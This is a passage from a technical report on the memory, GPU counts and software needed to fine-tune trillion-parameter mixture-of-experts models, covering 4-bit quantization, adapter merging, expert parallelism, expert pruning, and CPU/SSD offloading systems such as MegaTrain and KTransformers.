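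Dettmers and colleagues and Snowflake both started with 16-bit weights and compressed them themselves, but developers of the largest open-weight models now often compress the weights before release. DeepSeek-V3 came out at 8 bits in December 2024. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a version of Kimi K2 with 4-bit experts that generates text about twice as fast, and reports all its benchmark scores at 4-bit precision. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* reports that the download shrank from about 1 terabyte to 594 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V4, with versions of 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, also came out with 4-bit experts in April 2026, as did Kimi K3 in July.

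These developers use quantization-aware training. The computer keeps a precise master copy of the weights. At each step it rounds them to 4 bits, runs the model with the rounded weights and measures the error. It then updates the master copy as if the rounding had not happened. Over many steps the model learns to work well after rounding. DeepSeek-V4's master copy has 32 bits per weight, according to *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026). So this method produces a small file but doesn't save memory during training.

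Only part of Kimi K3 has 4-bit weights. Throughout supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Moonshot AI rounded the routed experts, which hold most of the parameters, and kept the attention layers, the shared experts and the routers (which choose the experts) at higher precision. The attention weights take up about 72 gigabytes. If they are at 16 bits, the download is roughly 50 gigabytes larger than it would be with 4-bit attention weights.

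When users on Hugging Face asked for a 16-bit Kimi K3, others answered that none exists. Anyone can make one by expanding the file, and the expansion is exact because 16 bits can represent every MXFP4 value without rounding. But this doesn't restore the precision that Moonshot AI rounded away, and the weights then take up about 5.6 terabytes of memory.

Much training software has needed that expansion. In NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V3* guide, users convert the 8-bit download to 16 bits before training, which doubles its size. In *TAPIOCA* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose experts are stored in MXFP4, at 16 bits on eight A100 GPUs. The GPUs had 640 gigabytes of memory in total, while the model's weights take up only about 60 at 4 bits. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source software for running language models, announced support for 8-bit reinforcement learning on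 DeepSeek-V4 when the model came out. A smaller download makes a model easier to store and run, but it helps with training only if the software can work with the compressed weights.

### Putting a change back into 4 bits

After training, a user may want to merge the adapter into the compressed weights to get an ordinary model file, but rounding can undo the change. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured this in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* on Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters. They had trained a deliberately small update, meant to improve how the model acts in long coding tasks without changing how it reasons. The typical weight moved by only 1.5 percent of the distance to the next 16-bit value, so most weights rounded back to their original values.

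By their measure, merging into the 16-bit release lost 66 percent of the update. Merging into NVIDIA's compressed release, which mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, lost 93 percent and changed none of the 4-bit expert weights. The surviving part also pointed in a rather different direction from the trained update. A standard adapter trained on the same data lost most of its benchmark gains once they merged it.

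Larger updates survive merging better. In the same project, 7 percent of the update survived a 16-bit merge after five training steps, and 38 percent survived after 158. The figures above come from an unusually small update, so an adapter that changes a model's behavior more should lose less.

There are two ways around the problem. Sandha and colleagues rounded the merged weights to the release format at every training step, so that the optimizer could learn a change that survives the rounding. This raised the 16-bit model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 60.7 to 69.1 percent, and the compressed model improved as well. The simpler way, which requires no rounding, is to keep the adapter separate and add its contribution each time the model runs. *TAPIOCA* did this with gpt-oss-120b.

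### The Kimi K3 reinforcement-learning run

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, which dates from the model's release, is the most detailed account of outsiders training a model of nearly three trillion parameters. It describes the work of the teams behind SGLang, which runs models, and Miles, which trains them with reinforcement learning. The teams were not entirely outsiders, since Moonshot AI and NVIDIA collaborated with them.

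The training run used 16 servers with four GB300 GPUs each. The 64 GPUs had about 19 terabytes of usable memory in total. The run trained a rank-32 adapter on math problems for 12 hours, in 60 rounds of about 12 minutes each. In each round, copies of the model with 4-bit experts generated 64 answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The system scored the answers, a separate 16-bit copy used the scores to update the adapter, and the new adapter went back to the copies that generated answers.

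The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 13 of the 30 problems (43.3 percent) to 23 (76.7 percent), and was still rising when the training time ran out. The test had the same 4,096-token limit as the training, and a correct solution that ran past it counted as a miss. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to finish sooner rather than learning more mathematics. This matters little for the hardware question, because half a day of training an adapter a small fraction of the model's size clearly changed the model's behavior.

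Compression worked well on the generating side. The copies of the model there used the weights as Moonshot AI had published them and added the adapter's contribution separately at 16 bits, so nothing had to be merged or rounded again. The training side stored the same model at a different precision, so the two sides assigned slightly different probabilities to the same words. This difference stayed small and constant for all 12 hours. If it had grown, the adapter would have been learning from answers that its own version of the model would not have given.

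Compression saved no memory on the training side, because the fixed weights were kept at 16 bits. The training copy started at about 155 GiB per GPU, or nearly 10,000 GiB across the cluster. That total is almost twice what the 16-bit weights alone require. The generating side peaked at about 225 GiB per GPU, partly because it also had to store the text of every answer in progress. Each GPU had 277 GiB, too little for both at once, so training and generation alternated.

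The run used 768 GPU-hours, more than a hundred times what the training arithmetic alone would take. It generated at most 15.7 million tokens, and by the standard formula, the arithmetic of training on that many takes about 7 hours on a single H100. Some of the difference comes from generating answers one token at a time, which leaves GPUs idle, but the run needed the cluster largely for its memory.

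A QLoRA-style training copy would have needed about 1.5 terabytes for the fixed weights, which a node of eight B300s can hold. In theory, supervised fine-tuning of Kimi K3 could then run on one expensive server instead of a cluster, but a run with a 16-bit training copy can't show whether this works in practice.

### What developers mean by 4-bit training

Several organizations have trained models with more than 200 billion parameters "in 4 bits", but most of this work used 4-bit numbers for the arithmetic, not for storage in memory. It therefore doesn't show that a model can be trained while its weights stay compressed.

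NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model whose pretraining, the long first stage of training, used the 4-bit format NVFP4 for 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA believed this was the largest successful demonstration of such training at the time. The last 15 percent of the layers and several other sensitive parts stayed at higher precision. To estimate the effect of using 4 bits, the team copied the unfinished model at three points, continued each copy at 16 bits for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses with those of the 4-bit run. On average they differed by less than 0.4 percent. The estimate is indirect because nobody trained the whole model a second time at 16 bits, but it fits a trend of smaller gaps in larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports gaps of less than 1 percent for a small model and less than 0.6 percent for a larger one.

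Losses of this size barely show up in tests. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 62.62 for the same model trained at 8 bits. Its average on coding tests was lower, at 56.7 against 59.5, but the NVIDIA team thought the difference might be noise.

The same paper explains why none of this helps someone who is short of memory. The computer rounds numbers to 4 bits just before multiplying them, but stores the main weights, the gradients and the optimizer state at 32 bits. That comes to the usual 16 bytes per weight, or 8.8 terabytes for a 550-billion-parameter model. Developers do gain speed, but often less than the hardware figures suggest. A GB300 can multiply 4-bit numbers six times as fast as 16-bit ones, yet *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training as a whole became only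 about 20 percent faster.

Reinforcement learning benefits more because so much of the work is generating answers. In *TRACE*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 4-bit generation on Alibaba's models, including the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. Rounding can magnify tiny differences between the copy of the model that generates answers and the copy being trained. In one of their examples, the two copies calculate 59.76 and 60.24 for the same activation. After scaling, these become 2.49 and 2.51, which round to 2 and 3, so a difference of 0.48 becomes 24 when the scaling is reversed. In a mixture-of-experts model, such differences can also send the same token to different experts in the two copies. TRACE records how the generating copy rounded and makes the training copy round the same way where it can.

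| Model | Test | 16-bit generation | Ordinary 4-bit method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | average of four math and coding tests | 74.9 | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | DeepSWE (coding) | 33.4 | 28.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125 billion | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 68.8 | 60.4 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion | GDPval (office work) | 90.3 | 88.7 | 90.2 |

The largest model lost only 1.6 points with the ordinary method, but this does not show that large models tolerate rounding better, because the tests differ and Wang and colleagues trained the largest model for 50 steps and the smallest for 400. In the smaller models, the mismatch between the copies grew during training, so most of the damage would not appear in a short run. With TRACE, the drop in score nearly disappears at every size, and on the smallest model generation was up to 5.4 times as fast as at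 16 bits. However, the training copy only imitates the rounding, and its backward pass stays at 16 bits.

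## Are mixture-of-experts models harder to change than dense ones?

Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and the other trillion-parameter models that people most want to adapt are mixture-of-experts models. Fine-tuning one takes about as much memory as fine-tuning a dense model with the same number of parameters, but far less arithmetic. Unlike with a dense model, the software also has to spread hundreds of experts over many GPUs and send each token to the right ones.

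### One token in one layer

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain experts. Each of those 58 layers has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 routed experts, of which eight process any given token. When a token reaches the experts, the layer's attention part has already added information from earlier tokens, and the token is a list of 7,168 numbers. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes what happens next:

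1. The router holds one list of 7,168 numbers for each routed expert. It multiplies the token's list by each of these, number by number, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1.
2. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores, after a small correction that evens out the load.
3. It divides each of the eight scores by their total, which gives each expert a share. If the scores add up to 4 and one of them is 0.8, that expert's share is 0.2.
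4. The shared expert and the eight chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up the results.

If u is the token's list, S the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ the chosen experts and g₁ to g₈ their shares, the output is

u + S(u) + g₁E₁(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)

The next token goes through the same steps and may get eight different experts.

Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, or about 44 million weights. The routed experts therefore hold about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Only the experts that process a token take part in its forward and backward pass, but full-parameter fine-tuning has to keep gradients and optimizer states for every expert. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would do about as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3. By the 16-byte rule, it would need 0.59 terabytes, which fits on one node of eight H100s, while DeepSeek-V3 needs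 17 such nodes.

Activations also take more memory than expected from the arithmetic, because each token is copied to eight experts. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts the memory for training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs at 199.5 gigabytes per GPU before any savings, including 131 gigabytes for activations. Some of that is easy to avoid. Applying each expert's share earlier in the calculation gives the same result and saves 26 gigabytes, and recalculating selected activations instead of storing them saves another 42. These figures are for large-scale training. A small fine-tuning job can also reduce activation memory by using shorter texts and smaller batches.

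### Dividing the model among GPUs

Engineers often combine sharding with other ways of splitting the work:

- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a few consecutive layers, and tokens pass from group to group as on an assembly line. Some GPUs sit idle while the line fills and empties.
- Tensor parallelism cuts each weight matrix into pieces, and the GPUs combine their partial results after multiplying. This suits the large matrices of dense models. An expert's matrices are already small, and smaller pieces would leave each GPU with too little work between exchanges.
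- Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and puts different experts on different GPUs.

DeepSeek divided its model into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's 256 routed experts over 64 GPUs in eight nodes, with four experts on each GPU. It did not use tensor parallelism.

Expert parallelism requires GPUs to exchange data for each token. A token's list of numbers starts on one GPU, and its eight experts are mostly on others, so the first GPU sends out copies and the others send back their results. At 16 bits per number, a copy takes about 14 kilobytes. Sending eight copies and receiving eight results moves 229 kilobytes per layer, or 13 megabytes over 58 layers, and the backward pass doubles this to about 27 megabytes per token.

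GPUs in the same node of DeepSeek's cluster exchange data at 160 gigabytes a second, but the links between nodes carry only 50. If all the copies of tokens took the slower route, 64 GPUs would need about 83 seconds to exchange the data for ten million tokens and, at 400 trillion operations a second each, about 87 seconds to do the arithmetic. This is consistent with DeepSeek's description of the ratio of computation to communication as roughly one to one. The company reduced the traffic by sending each token to at most four nodes, and had the GPUs process one batch while they exchanged data for another.

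Without such measures, the exchange can take up to 60 percent of training time, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. That would have been very expensive for DeepSeek, which trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens, but someone fine-tuning on ten million tokens would lose only a few minutes.

Older training software also made the minimum cluster larger than the model needed. If a job split long texts eight ways and experts eight ways, the software multiplied the two numbers and required at least 64 GPUs. NVIDIA's current software lets the same GPUs do both, which lowers the minimum to eight if the model fits in their memory.

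### Uneven routing

A router does not naturally give every expert the same amount of work. For instance, it may send most of the tokens in medical texts to a small group of experts. The other GPUs then have to wait for the ones that hold those experts. If one GPU receives three times its fair share of the tokens, the layer takes about three times as long, and that GPU may also run out of memory.

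Developers traditionally discouraged uneven load by adding a penalty for it to the training error. DeepSeek mainly uses the correction in step 2 instead. After each training step, the software slightly lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. This affects which experts the router picks but not the shares they get. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that balancing work across experts is not the same as balancing it across the hardware. For example, a GPU with one busy expert and three idle ones may have a normal load.

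On a small dataset, uneven routing can also leave some experts barely trained. In a perfectly balanced layer of DeepSeek-V3, each routed expert processes one token in 32, or 312,500 of ten million. With a dataset of 100,000 tokens, each would process about 3,100, and if the dataset covered a narrow subject, some would process almost none. In a dense model, every weight would be trained on all 100,000 tokens.

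Leaving some experts barely trained seems to do less harm than one might expect. In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 20 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and on sorting requests by purpose. The models scored 68.5 percent on average without a penalty for uneven routing and 58.6 percent with the strongest penalty. Pushing tokens toward less suitable experts apparently did more damage than leaving some experts alone, and an expert that a task never uses doesn't need to change for that task. However, the models were much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and the test questions resembled the training data. Different inputs might go to experts that the training had hardly changed.

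Adapters for thousands of experts take little memory. In the same experiments, a rank-1 adapter on every expert matrix scored 68.5 percent, almost as high as a rank-2 adapter's 69.1. For DeepSeek-V3, rank-1 adapters on all the routed experts would have about 411 million weights. At 16 bytes each, they would take 6.6 gigabytes, less than a tenth of one H100's memory.

### What published recipes use

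Several teams have published recipes for supervised fine-tuning of models this large, all of them on nodes of eight H100s:

- HPC-AI's *Shocking Release! DeepSeek 671B Fine-Tuning Guide Revealed* describes LoRA with Colossal-AI, an open-source training toolbox, on 24 GPUs.
- Amazon's recipe for its SageMaker cloud service, which appears in HKU SPACE's *Customize DeepSeek-R1 671b model using Amazon SageMaker HyperPod recipes*, uses LoRA on 4-bit weights. It needs at least 16 GPUs. DeepSeek-R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 that the company trained to reason at length, and it has the same design and size.
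- ScienceOne-AI's *DeepSeek-V3/R1-617B Full Parameter Fine-Tuning Guide* (2025), from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a Beijing company, updates every weight. The team trained on 128 and on 256 GPUs.
- HuiyingLi, in *Finetune Kimi K2.5 VL in NeMo Automodel*, presents an NVIDIA recipe from February 2026 that uses 256 GPUs. NVIDIA lists Kimi K2.5, which also accepts images and video, at 1 trillion parameters, with 33 billion active.

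The table adds Snowflake's and Lambda's recipes for the dense Llama 3.1 405B. The last column shows the cluster's total GPU memory divided by the number of parameters.

| Recipe | Model | Method | H100s | GPU memory | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | Llama 3.1 405B, dense | LoRA, 8-bit weights, some offloading | 8 | 0.64 TB | 1.6 |
| Amazon | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | LoRA, 4-bit weights | 16 | 1.28 TB | 1.9 |
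| HPC-AI | DeepSeek-V3 or R1, 671 billion | LoRA, 16-bit weights | 24 | 1.92 TB | 2.9 |
| Lambda | Llama 3.1 405B, dense | full-parameter, offloading | 64 | 5.1 TB | 13 |
| ScienceOne-AI, smaller cluster | DeepSeek-V3 or R1, 671 billion | full-parameter, offloading | 128 | 10.2 TB | 15 |
| ScienceOne-AI, larger cluster | DeepSeek-V3 or R1, 671 billion | full-parameter, offloading | 256 | 20.5 TB | 31 |
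| HuiyingLi | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | not stated | 256 | 20.5 TB | 20 |

Recipes for fine-tuning the same 671-billion-parameter design use from 16 to 256 GPUs, mostly because their methods differ. For both dense and mixture-of-experts models, the LoRA recipes use 1.6 to 2.9 bytes of GPU memory per parameter, and the full-parameter recipes use at least 13.

Longer training texts also require more memory. Amazon's 4-bit weights would fit on one node, but its recipe allows texts of about 8,000 tokens, which probably explains the second node. HPC-AI's example limits texts to 256 tokens and uses 24 GPUs. The company says offloading would reduce the number of GPUs below 24 but make training somewhat slower.

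Text length probably also explains why every ScienceOne-AI run without offloading ran out of memory, even though the 256 GPUs have almost twice what the 16-byte rule requires. The team trained with a context of 32,000 tokens, and activations for texts that long could easily fill the remaining memory. It also used sharding without expert parallelism, so the software had to copy the expert weights to the GPUs holding the tokens. One layer's routed experts take up 22.5 gigabytes at 16 bits, and each GPU needs room for the weights it has received.

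The same job ran on 128 GPUs when part of the data was kept in the servers' host memory (2 terabytes per server). It used only about 30 of the 80 gigabytes on each, so it could probably have run on fewer GPUs. Each saved copy of the training state took 7.4 terabytes of disk space, close to the size of a 32-bit copy of the weights and Adam's two averages.

The Kimi K2.5 recipe doesn't specify its method, but its 20 bytes per parameter are in the range for full-parameter fine-tuning. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tune Large MoE LLMs* lists 256 H100s for DeepSeek-V3.2 as well, and 64 for two smaller models. NVIDIA validated the recipes on these clusters, but smaller ones may also work.

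### Combining versions and removing experts

Some changes to a mixture-of-experts model require no training at all. Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, combined DeepSeek-R1 with V3-0324, an update of DeepSeek-V3 that answers more briefly. The two models have the same design, so every matrix in one has a counterpart in the other. For each pair, the team at the German consulting firm TNG calculated

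W = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the proportions of the two parents and add up to 1. They could also take some parts of the model entirely from one parent.

Their best-known model takes its routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. It scored about as well as R1 on their tests and wrote about 40 percent fewer tokens. They describe it as inheriting only R1's routed experts, but those hold about 97 percent of the parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that R1's reasoning is in a small part of the model.

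All the combinations tested produced working models. General ability changed gradually with the proportions, but a small difference in the weights could switch one behavior on or off. R1 marks the end of its reasoning before it answers. Combinations with at least 50.4 percent R1 usually did this too, while those with less generally did not.

The team tested its models on servers with eight H100s or eight of AMD's MI325X cards. The merge itself needs much less hardware because the software processes the weight files in order, in 91,991 pieces, and never has to hold a whole model in memory. At 8 bits, the two parent models and the merged model take up about 2 terabytes of disk space. But a merge can only combine changes that someone has already trained, so it mostly helps people building on earlier work.

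Removing experts makes a model smaller. In *REAP the Experts* (2025), Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues from the chip company Cerebras and the University of Calgary removed a quarter or half of the experts from each layer of several models, the largest of them Kimi K2, without further training. To choose which experts to remove, they ran each model on sample texts. For every token that used an expert, they multiplied the weight the model gave that expert by the size of its output. They then averaged the results for each expert and removed the experts with the lowest averages. Because the average covers only tokens that used the expert, a rarely used expert can be kept if it contributes a lot when it is used.

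The alternative, removing the experts that the router picks least often, ruined Kimi K2's performance. The table shows scores in percent after removing half of the experts.

| Test | Original Kimi K2 | REAP | Least-used experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding tasks | 63.1 | 62.4 | 5.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55.4 | 57.6 | 0 |
| Tool use | 66.6 | 56.4 | 21.8 |
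| Multiple-choice questions | 78.0 | 64.3 | 43.9 |

Coding ability stayed almost intact, while tool use and general knowledge got worse. But when Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead of programming examples as the sample texts, several pruned models lost their ability to write code.

Choosing which experts to keep requires only hardware that can run the model. The version of Kimi K2 in these tests had 4-bit weights, which fit on one node of eight H100s. The sample was at most 200 million tokens, and processing that many takes about nine H100-hours of arithmetic. Removing half the experts roughly halves the memory needed for any later fine-tuning. This is less useful to someone who wants all of the original model's abilities, because the smaller model has lost some of them.

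The same team also tried averaging several experts from one layer into a single expert, which usually worked worse than removing them. Halving the number of experts in Qwen3-30B, one of Alibaba's smaller models, lowered its average coding score from 55.8 percent to 39.7 with the better averaging method, but only to 54.1 with REAP, which removes experts. TNG succeeded by averaging two versions of the same expert, whose weights were similar because fine-tuning changes them only slightly. The weights of different experts in one layer differ much more, so their average may do none of their jobs well.

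### Behavior that many experts share

Weight editing may be harder in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one. In a dense model, every token passes through the same weights, so a change to one matrix affects every token. A change to one of DeepSeek-V3's 14,848 routed experts affects only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If a behavior depends on many experts, an edit that misses some of them might work for one input and fail for another. Changing the attention layers would affect every token, but it could also alter which experts the router picks.

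The experiments by Li and colleagues are consistent with this, although they used training. Adapters on the attention layers alone scored 61.7 percent on the new tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for adapters on the experts alone. The attention adapters also lowered MMLU-Pro scores more, by 10.4 points compared with 3.3.

Training largely avoids the problem of finding the right experts. The backward pass sends the error through whichever experts processed each token, so nobody has to know in advance where a behavior is stored. The number of experts is therefore a weak obstacle to anyone with the resources to train an adapter, and mostly affects people who want to change the model without training.

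Mixture-of-experts models have an advantage when GPU memory is short, because only a few experts process each token and the rest can stay in host memory. This helps less in training than in generating text for one user, because the many tokens in a training step together use nearly the whole model. In DeepSeek-V3, for example, a batch of 4,096 tokens requires 32,768 expert assignments in each layer, an average of 128 per routed expert.

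## Can a machine at home or in a small office do it?

A single machine with two gaming GPUs can train an adapter for DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2 at 40 to 47 tokens a second if it has 1.2 to 2 terabytes of host memory. That is enough to process a thousand short examples in an afternoon. But an ordinary desktop holds only a fraction of that memory, so the job needs a server fitted with gaming GPUs.

Offloading makes this possible by keeping most of the model in host memory or on a solid-state drive (SSD).

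### How offloading developed

Two systems from 2021, ZeRO-Offload and ZeRO-Infinity, established the approach. ZeRO-Offload splits the work between the GPU and the computer's main processor. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation*, describe one training step:

1. The processor copies the latest weights from host memory to the GPU.
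2. The GPU runs the forward and backward passes and sends the gradients back to host memory as it calculates them.
3. The processor uses the gradients to update the weights. The optimizer state never leaves host memory.

This division makes sense because updating a weight takes very little arithmetic but requires reading and writing several stored values. Sending those values to the GPU and back would take longer than doing the update on the slower processor.

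However, the GPU still has to hold all the 16-bit weights. A 24-gigabyte gaming card could hold 12 billion of them if it held nothing else. In *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, Yang and Wen (2026) found that ZeRO-Offload could handle at most 8 billion in practice. DeepSeek-V3 would still need 17 H100s. ZeRO-Infinity removed this limit by keeping the weights, too, in host memory or on SSDs and loading them onto the GPU a part at a time.

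Both systems left expensive hardware idle part of the time. Yao and colleagues found that the GPU was busy only 63 percent of the time when training GPT-2 with ZeRO-Offload. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) reports that the GPU was idle for 40 to 50 percent of each step on newer hardware. The CPU waits for all the gradients before it starts updating the weights, and the GPU then waits for the new weights. Later systems mostly improve on this by making the two work at the same time.

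### Why training tolerates a slow connection

A GPU reads its own memory much faster than it receives data from host memory. An H200 reads its memory at 4,800 gigabytes a second, while Yuan and colleagues put the usable speed of PCIe 4.0, a common connection to host memory, at about 26. At that speed, the 16-bit weights of Llama 3.1 405B take 31 seconds to reach the GPU.

That would be far too slow for a chatbot with one user. The model has to use all its weights for every token, so a reply of 500 tokens would take over four hours. In training, the whole text already exists, so the GPU can process thousands of tokens with each layer before it moves on to the next. The 31-second transfer then serves the entire batch instead of one token.

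Lian and colleagues give the arithmetic for a forward pass through a dense model. The GPU does 2 × tokens × parameters operations, and the 16-bit weights take up 2 × parameters bytes. The calculation and the transfer take equally long when

tokens per batch = operations per second ÷ bytes per second

*SlideDP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that four RTX 4090 gaming cards together reached 429 to 470 trillion operations a second on models with up to 32 billion parameters, or about 110 trillion per card. Dividing 110 trillion by 26 billion gives roughly 4,200 tokens, or eight to nine texts of 512 tokens. With larger batches, the next layer's weights can arrive before the GPU has finished with the current layer. The number of parameters cancels out, so a larger dense model takes longer to train but doesn't leave the GPU idle for a larger share of the time.

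A mixture-of-experts model is less suited to this, because each token uses only a small part of the weights, while a large batch needs nearly all of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, so the batch would have to be 18 times as large, or about 77,000 tokens. With smaller batches, it can be better to leave the experts in host memory and run them on the CPU.

### Training every weight with one GPU

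MegaTrain, which Yuan and colleagues released in April 2026, streams a model from host memory through the GPU one layer at a time. During the forward pass, the GPU works on one layer while the next loads, then discards the finished layer's weights. It saves activations only every few layers. During the backward pass, the GPU loads the weights twice more, once to recalculate the missing activations and once to calculate the gradients. The gradients go to host memory, where the CPU updates the weights.

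The GPU therefore needs room for only a layer or two and the activations, however many layers the model has. When Yuan and colleagues increased a model from 28 to 180 layers, the GPU memory set aside for the model stayed at 3.83 gigabytes and the speed fell by only 20 percent. In a separate test, the system lost 31 percent of its speed when it did not overlap the transfers with the arithmetic.

On one H200 with 1.5 terabytes of host memory, MegaTrain trained models with up to 120 billion parameters. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model of that size needs 1.44 terabytes, which nearly filled the host memory. The largest model was gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model, and the largest dense one had 72 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues call the method full-precision because it updates every weight without quantization, although it keeps no separate 32-bit copy of the weights. Omitting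 that copy did not visibly lower scores on a set of math problems, where a 14-billion-parameter model scored 92.5 percent after training with MegaTrain and 92.4 percent with ZeRO-Offload's successor.

The team also tested a gaming card, the RTX 3090 from 2020, which has 24 gigabytes of memory. It trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model at 341 tokens a second, or ten million tokens in about eight hours. The reported host memory for that run was 104 gigabytes, but 12 bytes per parameter would require 168, so the reported figure may not include everything.

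Yang and Wen's rival system, SlideFormer, fine-tuned a dense model with 123 billion parameters on a single RTX 4090. But on their high-end PC, which has 256 gigabytes of host memory, they report a limit of 24 billion parameters without any loss of speed and 90 billion with part of the training data on SSDs. The 90 billion figure is hard to reconcile with their description of the system, which keeps the 32-bit weights in host memory, because those weights alone would take 360 gigabytes.

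SSDs are much slower than host memory. In Yang and Wen's tests, using SSDs as fully as the software allowed reduced the need for host memory by 60 to 80 percent but also reduced speed by 30 to 50 percent. Speed rose almost in proportion to the number of drives.

SlideDP, from September 2026, coordinates several GPUs that share one computer's host memory. Yang and colleagues used it to train all the weights of a dense 72-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s with about 1.1 terabytes of host memory. They found that each additional billion parameters takes about 14.2 GiB of host memory, close to the 16-byte rule.

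These systems remove the limit on GPU memory, but everything still has to be stored somewhere. At 12 to 15 bytes per parameter, full-parameter fine-tuning would take 8 to 10 terabytes of host memory for DeepSeek-V3 and 34 to 43 for Kimi K3. Yuan and colleagues list 2 to 4 terabytes of host memory for a server with H200s, so the largest models can be fine-tuned on one machine only with LoRA.

### KTransformers and the largest models

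KTransformers is an open-source project for running and fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models on computers with little GPU memory. It keeps the routed experts in host memory and runs them on the CPU, while the GPU handles attention and the other parts that every token uses. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) describes how this division worked for running models before anyone applied it to training. In November 2025, the project connected KTransformers to LLaMA-Factory, a popular fine-tuning tool.

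This approach transfers less data because it moves tokens instead of weights. One layer's routed experts in DeepSeek-V3 take up 22.5 gigabytes at 16 bits, while sending a 512-token text to the processor moves only about 7 megabytes, and the results are equally small. The processor also calculates the experts' part of the backward pass.

KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* reports that LoRA on DeepSeek-V3 uses about 70 gigabytes of GPU memory at peak and 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes of host memory. Weights fill almost all of the host memory, since the 654 billion expert parameters take up 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits. The rest of the model accounts for about 34 of the 70 gigabytes on the GPUs.

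Each training step covered 16 texts of 512 tokens and took 203 seconds, or 40.35 tokens a second. At that speed, 1,000 examples of 512 tokens take about 3.5 hours, and ten million tokens about 2.9 days. An H100 with enough memory could do the arithmetic for the ten million tokens in about an hour and a half, so the lack of GPU memory makes the job almost fifty times slower. Three days is still not much of an obstacle for someone who only has to do it once.

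The processor's arithmetic accounts for only part of the delay. The processor ran at about 18 trillion operations a second while working on the experts. At that rate, by the project's formula, the experts' share of a step would take about 50 of the 203 seconds. The rest went to attention, moving data and other work, so better software could probably shorten the step considerably without new hardware.

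KVCache-AI tested the trained models on three tasks. One was conversation in a playful style, for which its report gives only sample answers. The table shows results for the other two, with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a 14-billion-parameter model, for comparison. BLEU-1 measures how many of a model's words also appear in a reference answer.

| Test | V2-Lite before | V2-Lite after | V3 before | V3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
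| Imitating a style of translation (BLEU-1) | 20.7 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 37.0 |
| African medical questions, short answers (BLEU-1) | 13.6 | 35.9 | 12.8 | 42.4 |
| African medical questions, multiple choice (percent correct) | 6.5 | 48.1 | 58.3 | 79.3 |

The training clearly changed both models, but part of the gain probably comes from learning the expected form of an answer. Before training, the small model scored 6.5 percent on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing would normally give. DeepSeek-V3 also initially scored below the much smaller model at imitating the translation style, which is weak evidence about its ability. The developers present the results as evidence that the system works at all. They used single datasets of at most 20,000 examples and did not repeat the runs with different random starting points.

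The first version was also limited to training an adapter on the attention matrices. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this worked less well than adapting the experts. The KTransformers update of April 30, 2026 added LoRA support for the experts.

KVCache-AI's *KTransformers v0.6.1* reports that the update runs 6 to 12 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload in the project's own benchmarks and uses about half the host memory of the previous version. It doesn't link those figures to DeepSeek-V3. If the memory saving applied to that model, it would need around 0.65 terabytes, which is too little to hold its experts at 16 bits. The software would have to store them in fewer bits, so the saving may not apply to a run with 16-bit weights.

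### Kimi K2 and Kimi K3

Moonshot AI reports that LoRA fine-tuning of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, ran at 46.55 tokens a second on two RTX 4090s. The machine also had 1.97 terabytes of host memory and 200 gigabytes of swap space on disk. A later version of Moonshot AI's guide, for Kimi K2.5, reports 44.55 tokens a second on the same kind of machine.

Kimi K2 is one and a half times the size of DeepSeek-V3, yet it trained about 15 percent faster. It uses 32 billion active parameters, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3, so it needs about 15 percent less arithmetic per token. Training speed on such a machine therefore seems to depend on the number of active parameters, and memory use on the total number.
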